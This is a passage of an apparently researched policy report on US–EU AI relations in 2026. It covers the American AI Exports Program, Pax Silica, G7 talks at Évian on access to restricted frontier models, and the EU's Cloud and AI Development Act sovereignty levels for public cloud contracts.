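| Data preparation | No supplier from a "country of concern", a legal list that includes China and Russia |
| AI models | Americans must own and control at least 51% of the model's owner, with an exception for open-weight models |
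| Security | No supplier from a country of concern |
| Applications, such as software for hospitals or schools | No supplier from a country of concern |

The hardware condition is awkward because TSMC makes most of Nvidia's best processors in Taiwan. The department treats 51% as a guide, so a package below it can still qualify.

Foreign companies can join a consortium but not lead one. In exceptional cases, the department can also let a foreign "National Champion Enterprise" supply the models or most of the hardware, but only in packages for its home country. Mistral could therefore provide the model in a package for France, but not in one for Germany. But if an American company installs and supports one of Mistral's open-weight models, the package can go to any country, though the American company would then probably deal with the customer. The department excludes all Chinese open-weight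 models.

The Commerce Department's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) describes two kinds of consortium. A pre-set consortium covers all five layers and keeps its package ready for any buyer. An on-demand consortium forms for one deal and covers only the layers that deal needs. The call for pre-set consortia ran from 1 April to 30 June 2026 and drew 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).

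In mid-November, the department chose 33 consortia led by 19 companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that Salesforce is also on the list. The on-demand route was due to open on 30 November.

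Officials can introduce these companies to foreign governments, refer them to federal lenders and speed up their export licences. Faster licensing may be the most valuable benefit, because the Commerce Department reportedly has a backlog and has lost many staff, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals For American AI Exports Program* (2026). But the department doesn't guarantee a licence, a loan or a customer. CyberScoop's *Commerce setting up new AI export regime* notes that officials have wide discretion because they choose packages by judging the national interest, without a fixed scoring system.

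The 33 packages are a catalogue, so they are little evidence of demand. Also in November, the Commerce Department (2026) announced an agreement with Qatar to allow exports of advanced chips worth tens of billions of dollars, but a deal between governments doesn't show that buyers want a consortium's full package. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, had advised the department to put commercial demand before geopolitical signals. IFP's *America's AI Exports Program* gives the example of a reportedly stalled one-gigawatt data centre in Kenya, planned by Microsoft and the Emirati company G42.

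The program probably matters less in Paris or Berlin than in places where Chinese suppliers are serious competitors. The department gives extra weight to markets where buyers are choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern. European governments already buy from Microsoft and Amazon without help from American diplomats.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is the State Department's initiative to secure the supply chains that AI depends on, including those for chips, critical minerals and energy. The United States launched it in December 2025 with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Israel, Singapore and Australia. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's senior official for economic affairs, designed it because he thought groups such as the G7 were poorly suited to the AI economy.

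On 23 June 2026, Roberto Viola, the European Commission's top civil servant for digital policy, signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington for the EU. Germany, the Netherlands and Greece signed the same day, according to a report by the Polish news agency PAP in XYZ's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*. The Financial Times expected 24 signatories by the end of that week. Alemanno told IEP Bocconi in November that some member states had joined but the Union had not. He seems to have been mistaken, because Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* also lists the EU among the signatories.

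The declaration isn't binding. It doesn't oblige the EU to buy American products or change its laws, or entitle European companies to use American models. It matters because of the direction it sets. Helberg presents Pax Silica as an alternative to efforts such as the United Nations' Global Digital Compact, which stresses digital sovereignty. He thinks digital sovereignty can lead countries to waste money duplicating each other's technology. Seven months before the EU signed, all its member states had adopted a declaration in favour of digital sovereignty, although they too rejected self-sufficiency.

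French critics went much further. *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica*, infoLibre's Spanish version of an article from the news site Mediapart, describes joining as an advanced form of vassalage. In it, Benjamin Bürbaumer, who teaches at Sciences Po Bordeaux, argues that Washington wants to secure the whole AI value chain, from raw materials to paying customers. "Vassalage" is a strong word for a non-binding text, but the timing supports some of the criticism, because the June export order was still keeping two Anthropic models from every European customer when Viola signed.

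Some partners see joining Pax Silica as a hedge. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs at the Canadian AI company Cohere, told Axios that governments were concluding they should join, work with American suppliers where they could and "build around what we can't". In August, the State Department started a programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

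### Pressure on EU digital law

Two EU laws cause most of the friction. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) limits how the largest platforms can use their power over competitors and customers, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to deal with illegal content and other risks, with fines of up to 6%. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are subject to both, though neither law was written mainly for AI models.

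On 27 July 2025, Trump and Ursula von der Leyen agreed a trade deal in Turnberry, Scotland. The EU accepted a 15% American tariff on most of its exports to avoid a higher one. In a joint statement in August, the two sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU also said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to align its technology security requirements with American ones. The United States promised only to "endeavour to facilitate" the chip exports once those requirements were in place.

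The Commission insisted that the DMA and DSA were not part of the deal. Four days after the joint statement, Trump threatened new tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. He didn't name the EU, but its laws were an obvious target.

Alemanno says Trump's return had an immediate "chilling effect" on the Commission departments that enforce the two laws. He accuses EU institutions of tactically delaying a decision in a large Google case that could lead to a record fine. He also says Washington wants a weaker Digital Fairness Act, a planned online consumer protection law. Alemanno studies EU law but also campaigns on lobbying, and he gives no figures, so his account needs other evidence.

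The clearest example is from September 2025, when Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, reportedly held up the Commission's decision to fine Google over its advertising technology because of the tariff talks. The Commission imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later, and Trump threatened a trade investigation in response. The case was brought under ordinary competition law, but the same department enforces the DMA.

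DMA fines have also been small. In April 2025, the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million. Apple's fine was roughly 1.5% of the legal maximum, which was about $39 billion based on its sales of $391 billion in the previous financial year. The Commission issued the first DSA fine, €120 million against Elon Musk's platform X, in December 2025, two years after opening its investigation. The United States responded that month by banning Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law, from entering the country.

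None of this proves that American pressure caused the delays. The Commission took nearly seven years to reach its first fine against Google, in 2017, and new laws usually start with cautious decisions. The evidence suggests that trade worries delayed some decisions and may have reduced some penalties, but did not stop enforcement.

The Commission denies that its laws are for sale. In July 2026, its spokesman Thomas Regnier told Axios that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". An EU delegation was in the United States at the time to prepare a regular dialogue on frontier models, chip supply and cybersecurity. Regnier's statement doesn't settle the matter, because the Commission can keep a law unchanged and still enforce it slowly. (The EU has also postponed parts of its AI Act, partly at the request of its own industry.)

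The Democrats' gains in the midterm elections of November 2026 may give Brussels more freedom to act. Alemanno thinks they weakened the administration's ability to dictate terms, but said two weeks after the vote that it was too early to tell whether EU leaders would have the courage to take advantage. He doubted that they would use their full powers in everyday decisions, because Europe depends too heavily on American companies. Trump also still controls export restrictions and can tighten them without a new vote in Congress. The pending Google decision will be a good test of whether Brussels uses its greater freedom.

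### The American case

The strongest American argument is that allies get excellent technology without paying to develop it. If Europe built a rival to every American product, it would have less money to spend on using AI in hospitals and factories, and the ECB wants companies to adopt AI quickly. Helberg's complaint about duplication is reasonable on this point.

American officials also argue that if the United States doesn't supply AI to the rest of the world, China probably will. Chinese law can require companies to cooperate with the security services, and Chinese customers and courts have little power to resist. A common set of American chips, models and security standards would make it harder for Chinese suppliers to become essential to an ally's electricity grid or government offices. European governments share much of this concern, and several have restricted Huawei's equipment in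 their mobile networks.

Security also justifies some limits on sales. A Chinese company that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips can rent time on them in another country's data centre. The Commerce Department moved to close this gap in November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) now restricts exports to foreign data centres that remotely supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other countries under arms embargoes. The department invited comments on the rule for 60 days. Europeans can hardly object to the principle, since the Dutch government also limits which ASML machines can go to China.

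### Selling and withholding at the same time

The same rule shows how security limits can also help American companies sell. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, which the department considers more likely than usual to let chips reach China. Companies with an American parent are exempt if they report certain information, so Amazon can equip a data centre in Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica, more easily than a Singaporean cloud company can.

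The exemption has a security rationale, because Washington can supervise an American company more easily than a foreign one. But it also pushes customers towards American clouds. The department can add other countries to the list, and it has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls.

The full-stack package makes the tension worse for a buyer. Suppose the French government bought one for its hospitals, including the hospital in Lyon. Chips, cloud, model and security would come from a single consortium, which would simplify the purchase but make it harder to replace any one part. If Washington then restricted the model, as it did in June, the hospital's summaries would stop. The department prioritises the consortium's licence applications but doesn't promise the customer that a licence will stay in force.

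An open-weight American model would solve much of this problem, because the hospital could keep its own copy. The department's rules allow packages to include one but do not require it. That looks like a missed opportunity, since Chinese developers already give foreign customers strong models that nobody can switch off from abroad.

Buyers outside Europe have the same worry. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help to set the controls "rather than having something that gets imposed". Customers can at least plan around published rules with clear targets, like the one on remote access, but the June order was a private letter to one company and gave them no time to prepare.

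American officials also disagree about what Europe should do. Trump told Axios that Europeans were "losing their way entrepreneurially", and his administration criticises them for lacking a strong AI industry. Helberg worries that countries will waste money building one.

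## What did the G7 agree at Évian, and what came of it?

At their summit in Évian from 15 to 17 June 2026, the G7 leaders agreed to keep talking about frontier AI. The one paragraph they adopted on it asks finance officials and cybersecurity experts to discuss the risks and share information, but sets no deadline. They also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give allies access to restricted American models, but adopted no text on it. By early December, the G7 had set up neither that scheme nor a joint group to test models, and the United States had declined to support the testing group.

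### Earlier work, from Hiroshima to Kananaskis

The G7's main work on AI began in 2023 under Japan's presidency, as the Hiroshima AI Process. Digital ministers met online that September and, according to a Japanese government summary, agreed on shared concerns such as disinformation, privacy and security. They also outlined principles for developers of advanced systems. The leaders published a full set of principles and a code of conduct at the end of October. Under the voluntary code, developers should test models for risks before and after release, report the models' abilities and limits, share information about incidents and protect model weights from theft.

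To show whether they follow the code, developers answer standard questions about their practices, and the OECD publishes the answers. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) counts 19 organisations in the first round, in April 2025, and 31 in the revised version published in October 2026. Seven were Japanese both times, so all the growth came from outside Japan. Answering is voluntary, and the G7 does not penalise companies that ignore the code.

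Canada's presidency in 2025 put more weight on using AI. At Kananaskis, the leaders adopted a statement called "AI for Prosperity". That December, G7 ministers followed it up with the *Statement on the SME AI Adoption Blueprint* (2025), which set out practical measures to help small businesses adopt AI.

Digital ministers met again in Paris on 29 May 2026, less than three weeks before Évian. Their G7 declaration covered secure AI, openness and adoption by smaller firms, the resilience of the digital sector, and children's safety online. American objections weakened the part on data centre sustainability, according to Agence Europe's *G7 agrees to protect minors online*. The ministers focused mostly on how companies build AI and how businesses use it. Two weeks later, Washington's order to Anthropic raised the question of whether the other members could use the best models.

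### The lunch on 17 June

The leaders discussed AI over a working lunch on the summit's last day. The French hosts invited 12 technology executives, according to The National. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, represented the largest American developers. Each of the other six members had a company there: Mistral from France, Black Forest Labs from Germany, Domyn from Italy, Sakana AI from Japan, Cohere from Canada and Synthesia from Britain. Sarvam AI came from India, a guest country.

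The guest list was much more balanced between American and other companies than the market is. Black Forest Labs makes image generators and Synthesia makes videos with artificial presenters, so neither sells a substitute for the models that Anthropic had just switched off.

President Trump sat between Altman and Hassabis. He had recently called Anthropic a "radical left" and "woke" company. European leaders planned to avoid that dispute and ask for access.

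### What the leaders signed

The leaders adopted nine texts, which Macron (2026), in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, listed at the end of the summit. They cover subjects such as Ebola, cancer, drug trafficking and critical minerals, and none is mainly about AI. The only paragraph on frontier models is in the G7's *Leaders’ Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth*. The leaders' call on protecting minors online also deals with AI, but for a narrower purpose. Together, the two texts ask for the following:

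| Who has to act | What the leaders ask for | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Finance ministers and central bank governors | To "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI, including in finance, and consider productivity and jobs | None |
| G7 Cyber Expert Group | To share more information and identify best practices, "as appropriate" | None |
| Cybersecurity agencies and existing G7 groups | To talk to each other more | None |
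| Ministers responsible for minors' safety online | To meet regularly and assess progress | End of 2026 |

A Reuters report carried by Japan Today said the finance ministers were to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets. The leaders' own wording is weaker, because ministers can "further discuss" a subject without producing an assessment, but it does require them to involve financial supervisors, banks and technology companies.

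The leaders had a practical reason to give the job to finance officials, because cybersecurity experts feared that a model like Mythos could make attacks on banks much more effective. The Cyber Expert Group already brings together specialists from finance ministries, central banks and financial supervisors. According to HM Treasury (2025), the group's October 2025 statement on AI encouraged governments to monitor the technology, work with companies and universities, and deal with new cyber risks. In the Évian paragraph, the leaders ask the group to extend this work somewhat.

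In the G7 call on minors, the leaders promised to support research on how chatbots and recommendation systems affect children. Some readers have found a larger commitment in its reference to "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models, but the same sentence gives their purpose as to "objectively evaluate impact on minors' safety". The leaders did not promise to test frontier models together for hacking ability or any other danger.

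In the growth statement, the leaders also urged all countries to avoid "arbitrary export restrictions". The passage is about energy, fertilisers and other commodities. They did not mention the American restriction on AI models, which had begun three days before the summit.

Macron described a more ambitious result to reporters. He said several democracies would build a platform to set common standards for frontier models and share what they learned about security, and that ministers would meet in September to finalise it. "This is exactly what we have agreed upon," he said. But no such platform appears in the texts the leaders adopted, so other governments could later treat it as a French proposal.

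### What the leaders and executives wanted

Newsday (2026), carrying an Associated Press article, reported that Macron welcomed Washington's recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but called its response "strictly nationalist". He argued mainly that nobody would buy American AI if Washington could shut it off at any moment, and that American companies would lose value as a result. He wanted the two sides' security agencies to cooperate first, and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed.

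European customers have kept buying American cloud services despite years of warnings about dependence, which weakens this argument. Macron's warning would be more convincing if Europe had a close substitute for the best American models.

Ursula von der Leyen also appealed to American self-interest. "We use each other's trusted technology, and our financial systems are interconnected," she said at the lunch. If a European bank can't find the flaws in its software and criminals break in, the damage can spread to the American banks it does business with. She added that Europe offers a large market for industrial AI in return for American models, and praised American efforts to make companies release powerful models responsibly. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, wanted the technology to be available to all countries and said Europe also had to catch up.

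Von der Leyen's case is strongest for defensive tools at banks, power companies and other connected businesses. It is weaker for a European company that wants the newest model to write software more cheaply, because an American official may see that company as a competitor.

Altman asked governments to create an international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing", provide impartial analysis of what models can do, and give countries a place to cooperate. He told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." Amodei and Hassabis instead urged a coalition led by the United States.

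These proposals differ on who would be in charge. Altman's forum could in principle include any country, even China, and its findings would need to be credible to all of them. An American-led coalition could agree faster because its members already share intelligence and military ties, but members other than the US would have less influence over the rules. Neither proposal would by itself entitle a French bank to use a restricted model. Even if the forum found a model safe, the US government could still refuse to let foreigners use it.

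The executives also had a commercial interest in what they proposed. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* points out that common tests would spare OpenAI from having to follow a different law in every market, while the cost of audits and legal work would burden smaller rivals more. The companies' warnings could still be right, since they see what their models can do before anyone else does.

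Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Aidan Gomez of Cohere treated access as a supply-chain problem. A manufacturer that depends on one supplier for an essential part usually looks for a second, even if the first is better and cheaper. Gomez said at the lunch that the G7 should produce "the second most capable AI" as well as the most capable, rather than leave second place to China. Both men's companies would benefit, as obvious candidates to be the second supplier. Their proposal is still a sensible answer to the June shutdown, provided that the second supplier's models are good enough to use and don't run on machines that Washington can also cut off.

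European executives did not all blame the White House. Uljan Sharka, who runs Domyn, said Anthropic had pushed officials into acting by promoting its models as exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in software.

### How trusted partners would have worked

At the opening dinner, several delegates asked Lutnick about exempting some foreigners from the ban. According to diplomats cited in Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, the idea was to give access to a limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies.

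Whether countries or companies qualified for access would have mattered a great deal. If France had qualified as a country, the French government might have decided which of its banks and agencies used the models. If companies had qualified one at a time, Washington would have chosen among them, and one French bank could have had access while a rival did not.

The main purpose was cyber defence, particularly against rivals such as China. A bank that wanted Mythos to check its payment software would have been a natural candidate. The hospital in Lyon would have had a good case for using a restricted model to check its own network, but a much weaker one for using it to summarise patient records.

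Washington would have made the final decision. Al Majalla compares the idea to American controls on advanced chips, under which the US government sets the terms and some allies get more than others. A trusted-partner list could have divided the EU, as the withdrawn chip rule of 2025 would have. The diplomats described no role for allies in choosing the partners and no way for a country to appeal its removal.

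Still, the allies had no access to either model that week, so the scheme would have been an improvement. The European diplomats argued that the United States and its allies would do better against China if they shared their innovations. They had little to bargain with, so access that Washington could withdraw was probably the most they could expect.

### What happened between July and December

The allies lost their main reason for urgency when Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, though access to Mythos 5 was not restored as widely as access to Fable 5. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that, as NATO leaders prepared to meet in Ankara in early July, Washington was still deciding which allies could use the models best at hacking.

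The G7 never set up the scheme discussed at Évian. The US government runs a "trusted partner" programme, but it lets selected companies use advanced models before their public release. Even American companies struggled to understand how it worked, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*. In November, the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan was still urging priority access for Australia, Britain and the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, as Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia* reported. This suggests that close allies did not yet have a settled right to it.

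The ministers' talks that Macron had promised for September took place. On 22 September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed with his G7 counterparts a "technology stability board" that would evaluate AI models before their release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. Prime Minister Mark Carney had suggested modelling it on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations. The new board had not been launched by then.

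On the same day, 20 countries, including Canada and Germany, issued a statement at the United Nations. They asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards for AI, enable verification and bring governments together when models become dangerously capable. Trump told the General Assembly that day that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

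France tried again on 20 October, at an online meeting of G7 digital ministers. Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* (2026) reported that the ministers had agreed to strengthen cooperation and consider common methods for assessing risks. However, the meeting produced a chair's statement, which summarises the discussion but does not bind participants.

The French chair distinguished the dangers of a model behaving in unintended ways from those of hackers or weapons-makers misusing it. The ministers discussed what developers could do at every stage, including before release. They also wanted to use existing channels such as the OECD and the Hiroshima reporting scheme, which suits Japan because Japan started that scheme.

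France's most concrete idea was a high-level group on frontier models. The G7 already has four groups that deal with parts of the problem: one each for digital policy, cybersecurity and financial cyber risks, and one under foreign ministries. If someone used a frontier model to attack several banks at once, all four might have to respond, and a senior group could coordinate them. But as 春夏冬 notes, the chair's statement mentions the proposed group only as an option.

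The United States did not support a proposed group that would test frontier models and share information about risks and incidents. Anne Le Hénanff, France's digital minister, told a Senate hearing that she had sought a commitment to the group at the September and October meetings, according to UA.News's summary of a Politico Europe report. Washington would not join a statement with the other six members and asked them to wait for its own assessment. France planned to reopen the talks in December.

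An unnamed White House official told Politico that the proposal was poorly defined and could create needless bureaucracy. He pointed to Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which he said already brought government and industry together. The complaint about vagueness has some basis, because a group that tests models needs staff, computing power and the developers' cooperation, and France's published text provides for none of them. But waiting for an American assessment would leave the other six relying on the government that issued the sudden order they did not want repeated.

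Macron then turned to a wider group. On 9 November, his office announced a joint text that governments and seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, had agreed to support. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that developers promised to disclose known risks and plan ways to interrupt their models, and that test results that aren't sensitive would go in a public directory. The announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more cooperation on risk assessment but said countries could supervise models differently. The text resembles the Hiroshima code but puts more emphasis on outside evaluation and on stopping a model that goes wrong.

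Despite the administration's dislike of extra bureaucracy, Washington was more willing to cooperate in new international groups of its own design. On 15 November, Japan and Britain joined it in signing a new declaration under Pax Silica, its supply-chain initiative. News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed to set up working groups on AI adoption and security, among other subjects.

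France also used its presidency to look at the companies behind the concentration. In early December, it hosted a summit of competition authorities on the main inputs to AI, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Any action would have to come from national authorities or the European Commission.

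### Sovereignty and cooperation at the same time

Raphaël Bitter of the G7 Research Group, a University of Toronto team that studies the summits, argued in July that members refuse to choose between independence and cooperation. He predicts in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (2026) that they will pursue both. He sees the presence of an AI company from every member as a sign that none wants to depend on the United States.

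This fairly accurately describes what most members wanted. Macron asked for access to American models and promised money for French ones on the same day, and Merz also combined the two. The description does not fit the United States, which already has the leading companies and can choose when to cooperate.

Bitter's evidence for cooperation is weaker. He quotes the pledge on "impartial evaluations and common standards" but leaves out the words that limit it to minors' safety, which makes it look as if the leaders agreed to test AI models in general. Without that pledge, the main cooperation he can cite from the summit texts is the request to the Cyber Expert Group. He wrote before the autumn talks and left open whether members could keep up both efforts for long.

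Some of his evidence for sovereignty also has little to do with Évian. The EU launched InvestAI in February 2025, and PROQCIMA, a French programme that began in 2024, funds quantum computers. These programmes show that European governments wanted more independence before June 2026, but not that the summit changed their plans.

The two aims can support each other. If France had a good model of its own, Washington would gain less by withholding an American one, and French negotiators could ask for better terms. They can also conflict, because a government that reserves contracts for its own companies gives American officials a reason to complain of discrimination and to be less generous with access. Since Évian, the other members have had much more control over the first aim than the second, because they can fund their own companies without American consent but need it to share the best American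 models.

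## How is the EU trying to build its own capacity?

The European Commission wants to triple the EU's data centre capacity, reserve the most sensitive public cloud contracts for suppliers that foreign governments can't control, and persuade private investors to fund most of a set of very large AI data centres. Its main legal proposal would change which cloud companies public bodies can use, but would do much less about a situation like that of June 2026, when the US government withdrew the AI models themselves.

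### The package of 3 June 2026

The European Commission presented its European Technological Sovereignty Package nine days before the American order to Anthropic. The package has four parts, according to the Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026). Two are proposed laws, the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) and Chips Act 2.0. The other two, an Open Source Strategy and a roadmap for using AI in the energy system, are non-binding policy documents.

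The suspension of Anthropic's models gave the package an importance that "no policy communication could have manufactured", according to the law firm William Fry's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*. But officials had been preparing CADA since late 2024, mainly with cloud companies in mind, and the text reflects that focus.

### More data centres, with faster permits

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) would have governments designate "acceleration zones" for data centres. The authorities would complete the planning and environmental assessments for a whole zone in advance and issue one baseline permit. A company building there would need further permits only for anything the baseline permit did not cover. Each developer would deal with a single office, and the permit procedure could take no more than 12 months from a complete application.

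The baseline permit does not cover connection to the electricity grid, which is often the longest wait. Governments would have to estimate each zone's energy needs, and grid operators would have to account for those estimates in their plans. That should help operators build in the right places, but it would not guarantee developers a connection date.

The Commission wants to triple EU data centre capacity in five to seven years, or 17% to 25% growth a year, and to meet all of Europe's needs by 2035. The financial statement attached to its proposal gives 2030 as the date for tripling. The target covers all data centres, not only those with AI chips, and counts them by location, so a new Amazon site in Spain would help to meet it as much as a French company's site would. The Commission separately aims to raise European companies' share of the cloud market by 2035, but gives no figure.

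The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out eight "grand challenges" for research, including frontier AI, industrial AI, and "physical AI" for robots and drones. The Commission could name some ventures, particularly in cybersecurity, "frontier AI priority projects" if they include participants from across the EU. When national governments give such a project computing time, the EU would match it from its shared supercomputers, as far as capacity allows.

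### The four sovereignty levels

The part of CADA that matters most for American companies is a system of four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services that public bodies buy. Each level includes all the conditions of the levels below it.

| Level | Main conditions | Who checks | Can a foreign-controlled company qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company, its servers and the customer's data are in the EU | The company itself, with a review by a national authority unless it is small | Yes, in most cases |
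| 2 | Staff and technical support are also in the EU, and the service has a "substantial" security certificate | An independent auditor, then the national authority | Yes, if it can show that its home government cannot get the data or disrupt the service |
| 3 | Staff are EU citizens, and no foreign country controls the company | The same | Only if the Commission has approved its home country |
| 4 | The service has a "high" security certificate, and the company effectively controls all its software | The same | No |

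The exception at level 1 applies to companies whose home country makes them report software flaws to the government before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has had such a rule since 2021, so the exception would probably exclude Chinese cloud companies from the whole system.

From level 2 upwards, nobody may use data from the service to train an AI system that a foreign company operates. The provider must also list all the software it relies on and block any remote feature that could seriously disrupt the service. If a foreign company supplies some of that software, the provider needs a plan for replacing it in case that company fails or that company's government imposes restrictions.

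Level 4 is much stricter about software. A company would have to prove that no foreign country effectively controls the design, development or maintenance of any component, according to *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

National governments would decide which purchases need which level. Within a year of the law's entry into force, and every two years after that, each government would have to identify the public activities that help preserve "public order" and assign them to level 2, 3 or 4. Governments would consider defence, policing, justice and border control, as well as sectors such as health, energy and transport. They would weigh how sensitive the data is and how much harm a foreign government could do by obtaining it or interrupting the service. All other public bodies would have to use at least level 1.

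The Commission expects most public services won't need the highest levels, but it could overrule a government that chose too low a level for something important.

### One ministry's contract

Suppose Portugal's justice ministry stores its files with an American cloud company and wants a new contract that includes an AI tool for summarising them. The government first has to assess the ministry's activities. It might put the public website at level 1, civil court files at level 2, criminal investigations at level 3 and witness protection at level 4.

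Five companies bid for the contract. Each could probably reach a different level:

| Bidder | Highest level it could probably reach | What stops it there |
|---|---|---|
| American company's ordinary European cloud | 1 | US authorities can demand the data, and support may come from outside the EU |
| American company's separate European cloud | 2, if the auditor is satisfied | Its parent company is American |
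| British-owned cloud | 2, or 3 if the Commission approves Britain | Its parent company is British |
| French operator running Google's software | 3 | Google controls how the software develops |
| European company with software it controls | 4 | Nothing, if it has the "high" certificate |

For the civil files, the ministry could choose any provider except the ordinary American cloud. For the criminal files, it could use only the French operator and the European company, plus the British one if the Commission had approved Britain. Only the European company could handle witness protection, so the ministry would probably split the contract instead of buying everything at level 4.

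When comparing bids for innovative cloud and AI purchases, the ministry would have to give some credit for a bidder's contribution to European industry, such as using chips designed or made in the EU. The Commission wants this credit to be "ancillary and not decisive". That is hard to apply, because any credit can decide the result when two bids are close.

If the ministry had to leave its existing supplier, it would have at most 12 months, though the authorities would take technical feasibility into account. The ministry in the earlier switching example needed 20 engineers for a year, so it would need all of that time. It could ask for an exception if no adequate service existed, if a similar tender in the past year had drawn no suitable bids, or if the cost would be disproportionate. Much would depend on how generously the authorities interpreted the cost exception.

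### The levels leave out the model and the chips

If the French operator won the contract for the criminal files and used a closed American model to summarise them, the levels would cover how it delivered the AI tool. They would not cover the model, because the European Commission excludes "the AI system itself and its underlying model" from its definition of a cloud service. The ministry could therefore buy a level 3 service and still lose the summarising tool if the US government ordered the developer to withdraw the model.

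The rule about foreign software might help, because it requires the operator to have a plan for replacing foreign components. But the definition leaves out models, so it isn't clear that they count as components. Parliament and the Council could settle this with a short amendment requiring a tested replacement for any foreign model in a level 3 or 4 service.

The levels don't cover hardware either, so a level 4 service could run on Nvidia chips. Leaving hardware out is probably unavoidable for now, since hardly any European data centre could replace its American processors. It also means that "no third-country control" at level 4 applies only to the company and its software.

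### How a foreign company can reach level 3

The Commission could open level 3 to companies from a particular country if the country met six conditions. The EU must have recognised its data protection as adequate, its cloud market must be open to European companies, and its government must give them equivalent access to public contracts. The country must also have no measures that let its government access data in ways that conflict with EU law, that let its government order a company to disrupt a service or enforce sanctions, or that prevent a company from supplying its most advanced technology.

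The United States would have trouble with all three limits. The CLOUD Act reaches data in Europe, American sanctions cut off the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, and the June order stopped Anthropic from supplying its newest models. Japan and Britain look like better candidates. Both already have data protection decisions from the EU, and Canada has one that covers commercial organisations.

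However, a strict reading of the condition on sanctions would exclude almost any country that has its own sanctions policy. The Commission makes an exception for foreign measures that are legitimate under EU or national law, so it would have considerable freedom to accept a friendly country's sanctions. It would have to withdraw its approval if a country stopped meeting the conditions.

No foreign country can get an exemption at level 4. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) expects non-European companies will rarely reach level 4 unless they set up European structures with enough legal and organisational independence. In practice, an American company would have to give up control of both the operator and the software. Google has given up control of the operator in its French partnership with Thales, but it still develops the software.

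### Chips and open source

Chips Act 2.0 would revise a law in force since September 2023. The European Parliament's summary of the package, *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), describes three aims: more investment in advanced chips, a more resilient supply chain, and more demand through closer cooperation between chipmakers and their customers. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* reports that the revision would also make it easier for the EU to invest directly in chip projects that involve several countries.

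The EU is emphasizing demand because Europe buys a small share of the world's most advanced chips, so a factory making them in Europe would struggle to find customers nearby. The first Chips Act set a goal of 20% of the world market by 2030, but the European Court of Auditors reported in 2025 that the Commission's forecast was 11.7%.

The Open Source Strategy aims to promote open European alternatives, which a foreign supplier can't withdraw, at every layer of the AI stack. CADA would turn part of the strategy into law by creating a shared catalogue of public bodies' software and a network of offices that help them use it. The article with "open source first" in its heading would only oblige governments to encourage public bodies to use open-source software, after considering security and cost.

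### Public money and hoped-for money

CADA itself comes with very little money. The European Commission plans to spend €9.3 million on running it between 2028 and 2034, plus the cost of 25 staff, most of whom already work there. Fees averaging about 2% of what participating authorities spend would pay for its joint purchasing service. Any large sums for research or data centres would have to come from other EU programmes, and the EU has not yet agreed its budget for 2028 to 2034.

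The bigger figures come from separate announcements, and they mix public money with private money that officials hope to attract:

| Headline figure | What it is | Public part |
|---|---|---|
| €200 billion, InvestAI | A target from February 2025 for total AI investment | €50 billion; companies and investors had pledged the other €150 billion |
| Up to €30 billion, AI gigafactories | The July 2026 call, with seven sites planned | Probably around a third |
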